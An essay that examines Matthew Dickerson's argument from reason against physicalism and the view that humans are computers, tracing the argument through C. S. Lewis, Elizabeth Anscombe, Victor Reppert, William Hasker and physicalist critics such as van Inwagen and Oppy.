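# Matthew Dickerson's argument from reason against physicalism and computational minds

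## Dickerson's book and the view it opposes

The argument from reason is a family of arguments in the philosophy of mind. They start from the fact that people reason, meaning that they sometimes believe a conclusion because they see that the evidence supports it. They try to show that this could not happen if a human being were only matter obeying physical law. C. S. Lewis gave the best-known modern version in *Miracles*. In *The Mind and the Machine*, Matthew Dickerson uses the argument against writers who think a human is a kind of computer.

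Dickerson is a computer scientist at Middlebury College in Vermont. According to McEwan's *Is the Mind a Machine?*, he took his doctorate at Cornell and works in computational geometry, where he is known for his research on Voronoi diagrams (maps that divide a surface into regions according to which of several points is nearest). He also writes about Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien. His earlier study of Tolkien, which Books & Culture's *The Doom of Choice* (2004) reviewed, is also about free will and heroism, two themes of his book on minds.

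Brazos published the book in May 2011, and Publishers Weekly (2011) ran a short notice of it. Cascade Books published a revised edition in the United States in July 2016, and Lutterworth Press published it in Britain in 2017. In September 2017, Dickerson defended his view in a public University of Waterloo debate (2017) against Jeff Orchard, a computer scientist who studies the brain.

### The question

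In the *Introduction* to the Lutterworth Press edition (2017), Dickerson asks whether humans, "in our totality", are complex biochemical computers. He separates this from the question of whether the brain computes. He allows that the brain may well be a powerful computer and that neuroscientists can help to find out. But a discovery about the brain settles the question about the whole person only if the mind and the brain are the same thing, which is the point in dispute.

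Dickerson calls neuroscience irrelevant to his question because people who study the physical brain find physical mechanisms, and no number of such findings could show whether something else exists besides the brain. That much is right, since even a complete wiring diagram of the brain would not rule out a soul.

"Irrelevant" is still too strong for someone with Dickerson's view, because he thinks the immaterial side of a person affects what the body does. If he is right, some events happen in the brain that its earlier physical state does not account for, even probabilistically. Neuroscientists could in principle look for such events. Failing to find them would not disprove his view, because brains are hard to measure, but it would be some evidence against it.

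### Naturalism and its relatives

Dickerson lists five doctrines that, in his view, make people into machines, and he admits that the first three are almost interchangeable. Strict naturalism is the view that only the natural, physical world exists. Materialism grows out of it. If only matter exists, then every effect has a material cause, and matter is enough to explain everything. Physicalism, as Dickerson uses the term, is the materialist view that the biological brain and the laws of physics and chemistry fully explain the human mind.

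Causal closure, the fourth, is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause, and that nothing non-physical affects the physical world. Naturalism implies closure, since naturalists think nothing non-physical exists. But someone could accept closure without being a naturalist, by believing in souls or gods that never affect matter. Dickerson insists that closure is a philosophical assumption which people often mistake for a scientific result. He compares it to a regional accent, which speakers do not hear in themselves.

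The last doctrine is determinism, which comes in several forms. Someone who believes that God fixes every human act is a determinist but not a physicalist, and Dickerson does not argue against that view. He uses "strict determinism" to mean that the state of the universe and the laws of physics together fix everything that will ever happen. For a physicalist who accepts strict determinism, this includes every thought a person will have.

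Some naturalists don't fit this description well. In a footnote, Dickerson mentions the philosopher John Searle, who denies both that there is any spirit and that the mind reduces to the brain. Dickerson finds this position hard to hold consistently and puts it outside the scope of the book. The exclusion is large, because many philosophers who reject souls also deny that the mind reduces to brain chemistry. Most of them accept causal closure, so whether Dickerson's argument applies to them depends on how much it relies on closure.

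### Why quantum randomness does not help

Strict determinism may be false. On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, some events at the smallest scale are random, so even perfect knowledge of the present would not let anyone predict them. A physicalist might hope that this randomness leaves room for some freedom.

Dickerson replies that some physicists expect to discover deterministic laws underneath the apparent randomness, and if they do, strict determinism returns. If the randomness is real, what the particles do affects atoms and therefore all matter, including brains. A physicalist can then accept causal closure, deny the soul and still say that the future is open. But a person's behaviour is now settled by the laws of physics together with chance, instead of by the laws alone. The chance events are physical too, so nothing has come in from outside, and nobody chose their outcomes.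 In *Naturalism and Nature*, the third chapter of the Lutterworth Press edition (2017), he describes the result as physical law "plus the rolling of a lot of dice".

He calls this a broader form of physical determinism, and for the first four chapters he uses "determinism" in this broad sense, as a synonym for physicalism. This is why his target is causal closure. He wants to know whether anything other than physical processes ever affects what happens, and it makes no difference to him whether those processes are strictly determined or partly random.

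Dickerson is a little imprecise when he writes here that quantum particles follow no currently known laws. Quantum mechanics is itself a law and gives the odds of each outcome very precisely, though on the usual interpretation it doesn't determine which outcome occurs. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because a dice throw with known odds gives a person no more control than one with unknown odds.

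His conclusion is more open to challenge. He says that under physicalism, laws and randomness determine what people do, and no individual's will does. That follows only if a will is something over and above physical processes. Suppose a woman's will is itself a physical process, in which her brain weighs options and acts on the result. Then her will does determine what she does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Dickerson's chosen opponents, holds roughly this view. According to Logos' *Daniel Dennett's Choice*, he traces the whole puzzle to exaggerated notions of free will and determinism. AI and Faith's review of *The Mind and the Machine* puts Dennett among the physicalists who "make clear that there is no free will under physicalism". That is wrong about Dennett, unless free will has to mean a will that escapes physical causes altogether. Dickerson has shown that randomness does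 not help a physicalist defend free will, but Dennett's defense does not rely on randomness.

### Kurzweil and the other opponents

The publisher's description of Dickerson's *The Mind and the Machine* (2016) names a book by each of his five opponents. Besides Dennett (*Consciousness Explained*), they are the biologist Richard Dawkins (*The God Delusion*), the psychologist B. F. Skinner (*Beyond Freedom and Dignity*), the philosopher Bertrand Russell (*Why I Am Not a Christian*) and the engineer Ray Kurzweil (*The Age of Spiritual Machines*). Skinner wanted to get rid of the idea of an autonomous inner person, whose existence, he wrote, "depends upon our ignorance" of the real causes of behaviour. Russell wrote around 1930 that nobody still believed humans were more than matter governed by material laws, a claim Dickerson fairly calls a gross exaggeration.

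Kurzweil is the main example. Dickerson has also lectured against him, under the title "Can Computers Reason (and Enjoy Sex)?", as Hilltop's *humans are more than biochemical machines* reports. In the Lutterworth Press chapter on nature, Dickerson quotes one of Kurzweil's predictions at length. Kurzweil expects that by the fourth decade of this century, brain implants will supply the sights, sounds and touch of a virtual world, and a virtual body will serve as well as a real one. He also expects people to replace the brain itself with better artificial parts, much as they already replace hips and heart valves, after which they will have little reason to keep the body. By the end of the century, he predicts, people will move their minds into computers ("We will be software, not hardware"), and death in the old sense will stop.

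While finishing the first edition, Dickerson learned that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt had started a foundation in his own town of Bristol, Vermont (population under 4,000), to work towards the same kind of immortality.

Dickerson thinks the prediction makes sense if one grants Kurzweil's starting point. If the mind is only the brain and the brain is only a computer, then the only obstacle is the brain's complexity. But Dickerson concedes that many thoughtful physicalists reject the conclusion, and he does not claim that it follows inevitably from physicalism. It doesn't follow, because Kurzweil also needs the copy to be the same person as the original, and he needs the computational view of mind. On that view, thinking is computation and humans are biochemical computers, so the same program on other hardware would be the same thinking. A physicalist could instead hold that the mind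 depends on living tissue, as digestion does.

Dickerson sometimes treats physicalism and the view that humans are computers as the same. In the Lutterworth Press introduction, where he states the book's thesis, he describes physicalism as the philosophy that humans are "complex computing machines (perhaps with random number generators)". An argument that computers cannot reason would seriously weaken Kurzweil's position but might not affect the positions of other physicalists.

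### Integrative dualism

Dickerson's own view is integrative dualism, which holds that a human is both body and immaterial spirit and that both are good. He calls the two "metaphysically distinct from each other, and yet intimately related", as quoted in DTS Voice's review of *The Mind and the Machine*. He distinguishes this view from Descartes's dualism, from the picture of the mind as a ghost operating a machine, and from Gnosticism, an ancient religious outlook that despised matter. The goodness of the body matters a great deal to him, and he objects that Kurzweil starts by affirming only bodies but ends up wanting to be rid of them, and so loses any reason to look after soil, water and air.

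The philosopher Charles Taliaferro, who wrote the *Foreword* to the Lutterworth Press edition (2017), had worked out a similar position years earlier, which Taliaferro (1994) called "integrated dualism". *In Defense of Integrative Dualism* (Taliaferro, 2021) gives the fuller account, in which a person is a nonphysical subject who could survive the death of the body but who in healthy life functions as a single embodied being. Embodiment consists in goods such as sensation, agency and cognitive power, and brain damage or trauma can break the unity. Taliaferro warns against describing the view as "a soul and a body", since the healthy person is one thing, but Dickerson's wording comes close to that description.

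That difference hardly matters for the argument from reason. The important point is the integrative dualist's denial of causal closure, which allows something non-physical in a person to affect what the body does. The publisher presents the view as a Christian alternative to physicalism, and Dickerson defends it as one, but Christians need not hold it. Taliaferro points out in *Mind and Consciousness* that some Christian accounts of the person are materialist.

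### The method and the plan of the book

Dickerson draws out what physicalism and integrative dualism each imply and asks whether anyone could live by or believe either view. He says he will not argue from evidence for or against naturalism. The first half of the book examines physicalism, with chapters on creativity and heroism, on ecology, and on reason and science. The second half takes up the same subjects on the assumption that integrative dualism is true.

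In the Lutterworth Press chapter on nature, Dickerson argues that if humans are wholly part of nature, then whatever they do is natural. The nature writer Gary Snyder accepts this, and applies it to New York City and toxic waste. Dickerson reasons that, under physicalism, people who dump sewage in a river are doing something as natural as grass growing and have no real choice about it. He tells readers that if they cannot really believe toxic waste dumps are natural, they are denying physicalism. He then questions whether physicalism leaves room for individuals. A human body is a cluster of particles following physical laws, but so is a volume of air with the same number of particles, and he asks what makes one of them a self. He concludes that physicalism leaves a world with no morals, choices or other selves.

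The form of the reasoning is fine, since physicalism is false if it implies something false. But the ecology example gives only weak support for the claims that physicalism has the implication and that the implication is false. Snyder uses "natural" to mean "part of nature", while a reader who recoils from the waste dump means something closer to "as things should be". One can call the dump natural in Snyder's sense and still want it cleaned up. The comparison with air is no better, because there are physical differences between a body and a parcel of air. Unlike the air, a body repairs itself and keeps its organisation for decades.

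Another test is whether a view rings true. That feeling is some evidence, but people once found it absurd that the Earth moves. The test of whether people can live by a view is similarly weak. AI and Faith quote Dickerson's charge that even the most ardent deniers of spirit cannot live and write consistently as though free will and heroism were false. If he is right, either these people are inconsistent or their view never had the implications he gives it, and neither would make physicalism false. Dickerson says that many leading environmental activists are physicalists who do a great deal of good, and he is glad that they do not follow what he takes to be their theory.

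Reason is harder for a physicalist to give up than heroism. A physicalist can accept that physicalism rules out heroism and remain a physicalist, but if they accept that it rules out reasoning, they can't consistently say that the case for physicalism persuaded them. This gives Dickerson's argument from reason, which he makes in chapter 4, "Reason, Science, and the Mind as a Physical Brain", a force that the ecology chapter lacks. He makes the corresponding positive case in chapter 7, "A Biblical Defense of Reason and Science", which gives the dualist's grounds for trusting both.

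## C. S. Lewis's argument and its revision after Anscombe

Dickerson takes the core of his fourth chapter from the third chapter of Lewis's *Miracles*, but the idea is much older. Taliaferro (2025), in *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, finds it in Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates imagines someone explaining why he is sitting in prison by describing how his bones hang in their joints and his sinews contract. The description would be true, but it would leave out that he is there because the Athenians decided to condemn him and he decided it was right to stay. Taliaferro thinks the same complaint works against naturalists who try to replace people's reasons with explanations that mention only matter. He counts Augustine, Anselm and Kant among the others who used some form of the argument.

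Plato objected that the bodily explanation is incomplete. Lewis made the stronger claim that if an explanation of that kind were complete, nobody would ever have reasoned. He argued for this in 1947 and again in 1960, and the two versions differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to the other.

### The 1947 argument

In the first edition, which Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015) has reissued as an e-book, Lewis defines naturalism as the doctrine that only nature exists, "the whole interlocked system", and that everything in it happens because the system was bound to produce it. He then points out that people infer almost everything they know, from the solar system to the Spanish Armada, from what they see, hear and feel. If inference gives no real insight into how things are, no science can be true. Lewis calls this insight the "validity" of reasoning. His argument runs as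 follows:

1. No belief is rational if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every belief.
3. So if naturalism is true, no belief is rational, and that includes the belief in naturalism.
4. Nobody can reasonably accept a theory that discredits all reasoning, because they would have to reason their way to it.
5. So people should reject naturalism.

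Lewis supports the first premise by pointing to how people treat each other's beliefs. Suppose a man thinks a dog is dangerous. He may think so because he has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house, or because it is black and a black dog bit him when he was a child. Either explanation could be correct, but the first supports his belief and the second discredits it. Lewis notes that the childhood bite may produce an irresistible fear, but it does so by association of ideas and not by argument from observed facts. Similarly, people stop looking for rats in the house once they learn that the man who reported them has delirium tremens.

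The second premise comes from the definition of naturalism. If the mind is a product of the total system, and nobody supposes that the system is rational, then even the best scientific reasoning has the same sort of cause as the delusions of someone with a piece of skull pressing on the brain. A naturalist who dismisses the delusions must also dismiss the science.

Lewis credits the shortest form of the argument to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his thinking, "I have no reason to suppose that my beliefs are true". But Lewis prefers not to rely on atoms, because his objection doesn't depend on their being material. Even if atoms were rational, they would be forcing him into a belief instead of persuading him by argument. In his next chapter he draws the boundary between reason and everything else, not between mind and body,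 and he is willing to count pleasures, fears and mental images as part of nature. So Lewis's argument, even if it succeeds, does not establish the whole of Dickerson's dualism. Its conclusion would hold for a creature with purely physical feelings and a non-physical power of reasoning. Lewis goes on to argue for God on the grounds that human reason must depend on a Reason that exists in its own right.

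Lewis also considers the reply that natural selection would have eliminated people with unreliable habits of thought. He answers that people know about natural selection only by inference, so the naturalist is assuming what needs proving. This answer is too quick, because Lewis himself says a few lines later that every attempt to prove reasoning trustworthy is circular and that everyone has to start by trusting it. A naturalist can also start by trusting it, and then ask how brains came to reason as well as they do.

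### Anscombe's objections

Elizabeth Anscombe, a young Catholic research fellow at Oxford and a student of Ludwig Wittgenstein, read a reply to Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. According to *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), she basically agreed with Lewis that naturalism is untenable but thought his argument against it was faulty.

Anscombe's simplest objection was to the word "irrational". Delirium tremens is an irrational cause of belief, since experience shows that it makes people believe unreasonable things. A nerve cell firing is non-rational, meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable, and nothing about it suggests that the belief it helps to produce is a bad one. A commenter on Victor Reppert's blog post *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* (2007) quotes her rule that a causal explanation counts against an opinion only if we know that opinions with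 that kind of cause are "always or usually unreasonable".

This objection is correct, and it defeats the argument as Lewis first stated it. His examples all come from a small class of causes already known to mislead people, but he needs a rule that covers causes in general. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013) examines six of Anscombe's criticisms and concedes this one for the same reason.

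Anscombe also asked what Lewis could mean by doubting whether reasoning is valid, since people learn the word by learning to tell good arguments from bad ones. "All dogs bark, Rex is a dog, so Rex barks" is valid, and "All dogs bark, Rex barks, so Rex is a dog" is not. Even if a scientist could explain, neuron by neuron, why one person gave the first argument and another gave the second, the first would still be valid and the second invalid. In a note printed with her paper, Lewis admitted that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant and suggested "veridical", meaning that reasoning tells us the truth. Anscombe's point preserves the distinction between good and bad arguments, but it doesn't show that anyone reasons, since a parrot could recite the valid argument without inferring anything.

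Anscombe's most important objection was that "because", "why" and "explanation" have several senses. Someone who asks a juror why she thinks the accused is guilty may want her evidence or the history of how she came to think so. Anscombe held that the juror's evidence makes her rational or not, whatever the history. An explanation can be called "full" only in relation to a particular question. "A stab wound" may be all a coroner wants to know about why a man died, but a detective will want to know more. So a complete causal account of a belief need not rule out a logical one. If a man has good reasons, Anscombe wrote, and "they are genuinely his reasons", then his thought is rational "whatever causal statements we make about him".

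Reppert, who became the argument's main defender, replies in *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* that calling reasons "genuinely" someone's own already says something about what produces and sustains the belief. The discussion under his post includes the example of someone who can list the evidence that O. J. Simpson was guilty but would have thought so with no evidence at all. It would be odd to say that the evidence persuaded this person. Reppert seems to be right about that, and most naturalists would agree with him. As *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (2017) points out, they tend to follow Donald Davidson, who argued that reasons can be causes. Anscombe's answer to Lewis is available only to naturalists who strictly separate reasons from causes, which few want to do.

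### The 1960 revision

The debate soon became legendary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* records that some acquaintances thought her criticism had crushed Lewis. But Anscombe remembered a sober discussion, and a friend who had them both to dinner a few weeks later noticed no bad feeling on Lewis's part. According to Smilde, Lewis and Anscombe each later claimed to have won.

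When Lewis rewrote the chapter, he kept the first six paragraphs and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones, according to Smilde's comparison of the editions. He removed the word "irrational", which had appeared twelve times, and softened the title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism".

The new part begins with Anscombe's point about the word "because". As *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) explains, Lewis now separates two senses of the word. In "He cried out because it hurt him", it refers to a cause-effect relation between events. In "It must have hurt him because he cried out", it refers to a ground-consequent relation between propositions, in which the truth of one supports or entails the truth of another. The cry is the speaker's evidence for the pain but did not cause it.

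Anscombe had used the distinction to show that the two kinds of explanation are compatible, but Lewis uses it to ask how they are connected. A belief is true or false, but it is also an event that occurs in a particular person at a particular time. If naturalism is true, earlier events caused it, and still earlier events caused those, back to the beginning of the universe. Lewis asks what the grounds have "got to do with the actual occurrence of the belief". If these causes are enough to produce the belief, good grounds did not help produce it, and a lack of them could not have prevented it.

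Lewis holds that a thought causes another "by being seen to be, a ground for it", and believing a conclusion in this way is rational inference. Simply being a ground is not enough, he argues, because people fail to draw most of the conclusions that follow from what they think. Suppose a woman works out the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are three and four. She squares them, adds nine to sixteen, gets twenty-five and concludes that the answer is five. If seeing that these steps lead to five did not help cause her belief, she was not doing mathematics, even though five is right.

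Lewis calls this seeing an act of knowing, and says that the truth that is known must determine the act. He thinks naturalists offer a full account of our thinking that leaves out such acts, and that any such account "is really a theory that there is no reasoning".

The new version is much better because Lewis no longer needs to say that physical causes are irrational or tend to produce false beliefs. On his account, a brain that reliably produced true beliefs would still not be reasoning unless insight into the grounds for those beliefs helped produce them.

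Smilde uses Reppert's terms to describe the change as a move from a "skeptical-threat" argument to a "best-explanation" argument. In 1947, Lewis argued that if naturalism were true, reasoning might not work at all. By 1960 he mostly assumed that reasoning works and asked what could explain it. But he had not dropped the skeptical threat entirely. In *C. S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism*, van Inwagen (2011) reads the revised chapter as an attempt to show that naturalism implies none of our beliefs is based on reasoning, which would make belief in naturalism irrational too.

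### Anscombe's later assessment

Anscombe reprinted her paper more than thirty years later in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). In the introduction, she called Lewis's rewritten chapter "much less slick" and more of a serious investigation. She still thought her criticisms of the first edition were just, but she now found that in making them she had not recognized how deep the problem was.

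Anscombe also criticized the new version. She objected that Lewis had returned to the idea of a "full explanation" without examining it, and that he seemed to have picked up the assumption that causes always work by universal laws. Her main complaint was that he had not explored his idea of an act of knowing determined only by what is known, an idea she called "obviously crucial". But she wrote that "we haven't yet an answer" to his question about grounds and the occurrence of belief, and she did not say the question was confused.

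Anscombe was harsher in a 1985 talk to the Oxford C. S. Lewis Society. *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* reprints a summary by the philosopher Gregory Bassham, who says she found the revised argument full of confusions and called the claim about being determined by the truth "damnably obscure". She compared a belief to a printed book. The printing machinery wholly determines every word on the page, but nobody thinks this casts doubt on the book's content.

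The comparison works against the 1947 argument because it shows that a non-rational cause need not discredit what it produces. It is less effective against the revised argument. A reader of the blog objected that the author largely determined how the press was set up, so somebody's reasoning helps explain the words. A book also doesn't believe anything, and Lewis was asking how a person comes to believe a conclusion because of the evidence. Even in 1985, Anscombe agreed that Lewis had found a real puzzle about how logical grounds can lead someone to draw a conclusion.

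### Reppert's six arguments

Reppert, in *Taking C.S. Lewis Seriously*, recalls that when he studied the argument as a graduate student, even Christian philosophers had mostly ignored it. His book *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003) divides it into six, each starting from something that reasoning seems to require. Richard Carrier, a naturalist, lists them in Internet Infidels' *Critical Review of Victor Reppert's Defense of the Argument from Reason* (2004):

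- **Intentionality.** Thoughts are about things, and it is hard to see how one lump of matter could be about another.
- **Truth.** Beliefs are true or false, but particles and their motions are neither.
- **Mental causation.** Accepting the premises must help to bring about belief in the conclusion, and must do so because of what the premises say.
- **The relevance of logical laws.** The laws of logic make a difference to how people think, though they are not located anywhere and exert no force.
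- **The unity of consciousness.** A single subject has to grasp the premises together, since nobody draws a conclusion if one person knows one premise and a stranger knows the other.
- **Reliability.** Human reasoning is a fairly dependable way of finding the truth, and a naturalist has to explain why. Alvin Plantinga's evolutionary argument is a relative of this one, though *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism* notes that he aims it at naturalism combined with evolution and not at naturalism alone.

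Separating these is useful because a naturalist might have a good answer to one but not to another. For example, a theory of how brain states represent the world might account for intentionality without showing that what those states represent affects what happens next.

Carrier mainly objects that Reppert treats the lack of a naturalist explanation as proof that there can't be one. Reppert's key premise is that no belief is rationally inferred if non-rational causes can fully explain it, and he needs that to hold for every possible kind of naturalism. Carrier is right that this is a very large claim. Reppert could instead make the weaker claim that some other view explains reasoning better, but then he would have to compare that view with the theories that naturalists and brain scientists have proposed, and Carrier says Reppert ignores most of them.

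### Hasker and causal closure

William Hasker traced the problem with physicalism to causal closure. Van Dyk (2020), in *Microphysicalism and Rationality*, sets out Hasker's argument and defends a version of it. According to the argument, an inference justifies a belief only if the logical relation between premises and conclusion plays a causal role in forming that belief. Logical relations between propositions are not physical, so if causal closure is true, they never help to form a belief, and no inference justifies one. Taliaferro, citing Hasker, makes a similar point against philosophers who say that mental events are brain events. He argues that if closure holds, those events have their effects because of their physical properties, not because of what the thoughts represent.

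Van Dyk thinks the argument should target only microphysicalism, the view that the behaviour of the smallest particles accounts for everything else and that no causation runs from larger things down to their parts. His version does not apply to physicalists who accept such downward causation. Van Dyk also finds Hasker's and Reppert's arguments from intentionality, unity and other features incomplete at best.

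Peter van Inwagen objects to Hasker that a principle of logic is an abstract object, like a number, and abstract objects don't influence anything. Taliaferro answers that the principle itself need not cause anything, because the thinker's grasp of it is the cause. Lewis made the same move when he wrote of a ground "being seen". The reply is fair, but it also helps the physicalist, who can agree that the grasp is the cause and add that grasping is something a brain does. The main dispute is then whether physical causes leave the grasp anything to cause.

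Dickerson's argument from physical causation takes up the strand about mental causation, in roughly the form Lewis gave it in 1960. He argues that if physical causes settle every belief, then seeing that the evidence supports a belief is never why anyone holds it. Like Hasker's argument, his relies on closure. Lewis's naturalist believes that everything happens by necessity, and Lewis thought that truly random particles would lie outside nature, in what he called the "sub-natural". Dickerson counts random events as physical, so his argument avoids one of the weaknesses Anscombe noticed, because it does not depend on every cause following a strict law. His other argument, about computers, is closer to the strand about intentionality, because it depends on whether a machine's symbols mean anything apart from the people who interpret them.

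## Can reasons move a mind in a closed physical world?

Reasons for God's *Physicalism and Reason* reports and builds on a lecture at MIT in which Dickerson gave the argument of his fourth chapter. The blogger says Dickerson claimed that reasoning needs a special kind of causation, which the blogger calls "ground-consequent causation", and that physicalism therefore cannot support the human ability to reason. The blogger seems to have added the rest, including an example of the form "If P, then Q; P; therefore, Q" and a closing comparison of physical humans to falling dominoes.

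"Ground-consequent causation" runs together two things that Lewis kept apart, one proposition's following from another and a person's seeing that it does. Only the seeing could affect what anybody believes. With that repair, the argument goes like this:

1. If physicalism is true, physical causes (with or without chance) fully account for every event in a brain, including the event of coming to believe something.
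2. A person reasons to a conclusion only if seeing that the premises support it helps to bring about the belief.
3. If physical causes fully account for a belief, then seeing that the premises support it does nothing to bring the belief about.
4. So if physicalism is true, nobody reasons.
5. People do reason.
6. So physicalism is false.

The blogger skips premise 3 and calls it contradictory to hold both that cause and effect govern everything and that logical relations can change our brains. The two claims are compatible if a person's grasp of a logical relation is one of the causes. The argument needs premise 3 to rule out this possibility.

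Premise 2 is less controversial. Leadership U's *Lewis on Naturalism* gives a similar premise in its outline of Lewis's revised argument: if rational grounds have no causal influence on our inferences, those inferences are not in general reasonable. Most physicalists can accept this. Premise 5 is very hard to deny, as van Inwagen shows with an imaginary philosopher, Phoebe. She is considering the view that no belief is ever based on reasoning. The view isn't self-evident, so she would need an argument for it, but if an argument persuaded her, her belief would be based on reasoning and the view would be false.

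Suppose Nora knows that if a red flag is flying at the harbour, the ferry is cancelled. She sees a red flag (P) and concludes that the ferry is cancelled (Q). A physiologist with unlimited knowledge could explain what happened without mentioning ferries. When Nora learned the harbour's rule, some connections between her neurons grew stronger. Now light from the flag reaches her retina and starts a pattern of firing. Because of those stronger connections, this pattern triggers another, which accompanies the belief that the ferry is cancelled. At every step, the electrical and chemical state of the cells determines what happens next, or at least how likely each outcome is.

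On the logical account, Nora believes the ferry is cancelled because she sees that this follows from two other things she believes. Dickerson has to show that if the physiologist's account is complete, the logical one explains nothing.

### Do physical causes exclude reasons?

Van Inwagen imagines three answers someone might give when asked why she thinks the Earth is round. The first is that the Earth's shadow on the Moon always has a circular edge, and only a sphere casts such a shadow from every angle. The second is that her parents and teachers drummed it into her. The third is that the state of the universe in the remote past, together with the laws of physics, made her belief inevitable. If her upbringing is the real explanation, then the evidence of the shadow probably isn't. But naturalism implies at most that every belief has an explanation that starts in the remote past, not that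 every belief comes from something like upbringing, and van Inwagen asks why such an explanation should exclude the shadow. He concludes that Lewis's argument poses no serious difficulty for naturalists.

He is right about the remote past. Even if the state of the universe a thousand years ago determined that a house would burn down last night, a dropped match still started the fire. Similarly, the past might have produced Nora's belief through her reasoning. Dickerson needs a rival cause that acts at the same time as her reasoning, and her neurons are the obvious candidate.

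In a talk posted by Internet Infidels (2020), the philosopher David Kyle Johnson denies that reasons and physical causes compete. He argues that the mind either is the brain or supervenes on it, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Lewis had asked how a mere lack of logical grounds could prevent a belief from occurring. Johnson answers that nobody could remove the grounds and leave the neurons as they were. If Nora had learned that a red flag means the ferry will leave early, her brain would have been different and she would have drawn a different conclusion. *The Argument from Reason and the Dual Process Reply* (2022) uses the name "dual process" for replies like this one, on which a belief can be caused both physically and by the person's reasons.

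Johnson is a little careless when he writes that "grounds" supervene on the brain. Whether Q follows from P and "if P then Q" does not depend on anyone's brain. Nora's grasp that Q follows does depend on her brain, which is all Johnson needs for his argument.

One event can have two complete explanations. A doctor can say that a patient fainted because she stood up too quickly, and a physiologist can explain the same faint by describing the drop in her blood pressure cell by cell. So if premise 3 is true, it must be because of something specific to beliefs rather than a general rule about explanations.

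### Does content do any work?

A belief's content is what the belief represents as true. If someone throws a dictionary through a window, the glass breaks because of the book's weight and speed, not because of what its words mean. Critics of physicalism suspect that if closure is true, the contents of Nora's beliefs likewise cause nothing. Her brain states would cause one another through their electrical and chemical properties, and it would make no difference that they are about a ferry.

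Some physicalists write in ways that encourage the suspicion that reasons have no effect in a closed physical world. Taliaferro quotes David Papineau, who says that his arm rose because he wanted to lift it, but adds that psychology is never needed to explain a physical effect, since a sufficient cause can always be described without it. Taliaferro finds this curious. Papineau can answer that the want and the brain state are one thing under two descriptions, so the want is not a separate thing that could lack a causal role.

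Taliaferro objects to identifying thoughts with brain states because someone could know everything about a person's brain and still not know what the person was thinking. That is weak evidence against the identity, because people knew a lot about water before they knew it was H2O. Taliaferro answers that chemists could establish that water is H2O by looking at what it is made of, while no search of a brain turns up a thought. But someone who did not already know which brain states were thoughts would not recognise a thought if they found one.

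Brandon Rickabaugh and Todd Buras have tried to prove that the content of a belief would cause nothing in a closed physical world. Miklós Szalai, who thinks their argument improves on Lewis's, sets it out in Internet Infidels' *Causes and Reasons* (2024). They argue that two people can hold the same belief even though their brains realise it in physically different ways. Each brain state has its effects through its own physical make-up. So the content they share is not enough to produce those effects, and the thinker would have reached the same conclusion from different premises or from none.

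This argument proves too much. A wooden peg and a steel peg both fit a round hole because they are round, even though round things can be made of many materials. The claim about different premises is also wrong if content supervenes on the brain, since different premises would mean a different brain state. Szalai similarly argues that a person who infers a conclusion has a different physical history from one who just believes it, and that a complete physical explanation would include this difference.

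Szalai is less convincing when he tries to show how an inference could be physical. He imagines an airport where one set of lights flashes for each plane arriving from the north, another set flashes for each plane from the south, and a mirror reflects both. Someone looking in the mirror can see that 12 planes came from the north and 13 from the south, which makes 25. But the mirror only puts the information in one place, and the person looking does the adding.

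A harder problem comes from physicalists' own accounts of the content of beliefs. *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason* (Oppy, 2022) identifies beliefs with neural states that have the right social and evolutionary history and the right causal connections to their surroundings. If a freak accident formed a perfect copy of Nora's brain out of stray atoms, the copy would have no history, so on Oppy's account it seems it would have no beliefs about ferries. Yet its neurons would fire just as hers do. The history that gives her beliefs their content therefore appears to make no difference at the moment of inference.

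A physicalist can reply that the history had its effect earlier. Nora's neurons have these connections because she learned a rule about flags and ferries, and she learned it because the harbour cancels the ferry when the red flag is up. Her brain is set up to go from one state to the other because of what those states are about. The copy has the same connections only by luck. This seems a good answer to the charge that content explains nothing, though in this account content helps explain why her brain works as it does and is not an additional cause when she draws the conclusion.

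Whether this is enough depends on what Lewis and Dickerson mean by seeing that a conclusion follows. Suppose Nora can move from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" on any subject, explain why the step is valid, and correct herself when she gets one wrong. Closure doesn't prevent a physical system from having these abilities. If seeing that a conclusion follows is just having them, premise 3 is false. If it is something more, perhaps a conscious insight that no list of abilities captures, physicalists still have to explain it, and Dickerson would have to show that they never could.

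### The inference on page 117, and Searle

Dickerson ends the first half of his book with an inference from how people behave. He observes that we normally act as though our beliefs were both effects of the physical world and causes of things in it. He concludes that in that case we must affirm "something more than physical nature" (2011 edition, p. 117, quoted in Glenn Kreider's review).

Nora believes the ferry is cancelled because light from a flag reached her eyes, and she is now walking to the bus station because of that belief. Someone who thinks the belief is a brain state can accept all of this, since brain states have physical causes and make legs move. To reach his conclusion, Dickerson has to add that the belief moves her through its content and that nothing physical could act in that way. This repeats the claim about idle content, so the passage gives his conclusion no independent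 support.

It also begins from how people act, which is weak evidence because everyone might be acting on a mistake. On his blog, Dangerous Idea (2017), Reppert starts from knowledge instead. He argues that people know they reason and cannot coherently deny it, so naturalism must be false if it implies that they don't. That is a serious problem for a naturalist like Alex Rosenberg, who writes, in a passage Taliaferro quotes, that we are "tricked into thinking" our conscious thoughts bring about behaviour. Rosenberg presumably hopes to change people's behaviour by giving them thoughts, which conflicts with his own claim. Oppy's position avoids this problem because he counts beliefs among the causes of behaviour.

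Dickerson leaves out naturalists of Searle's kind, and he may be right that some of them cannot hold their position consistently. Suppose a naturalist accepts closure but says that beliefs have properties that physics and chemistry cannot account for. She cannot reply, as Oppy does, that the belief and the brain state are the same thing, so she has to explain what the extra properties contribute when the physical ones are already enough. The objection about idle content is more effective against her than against the reductive physicalists Dickerson discusses.

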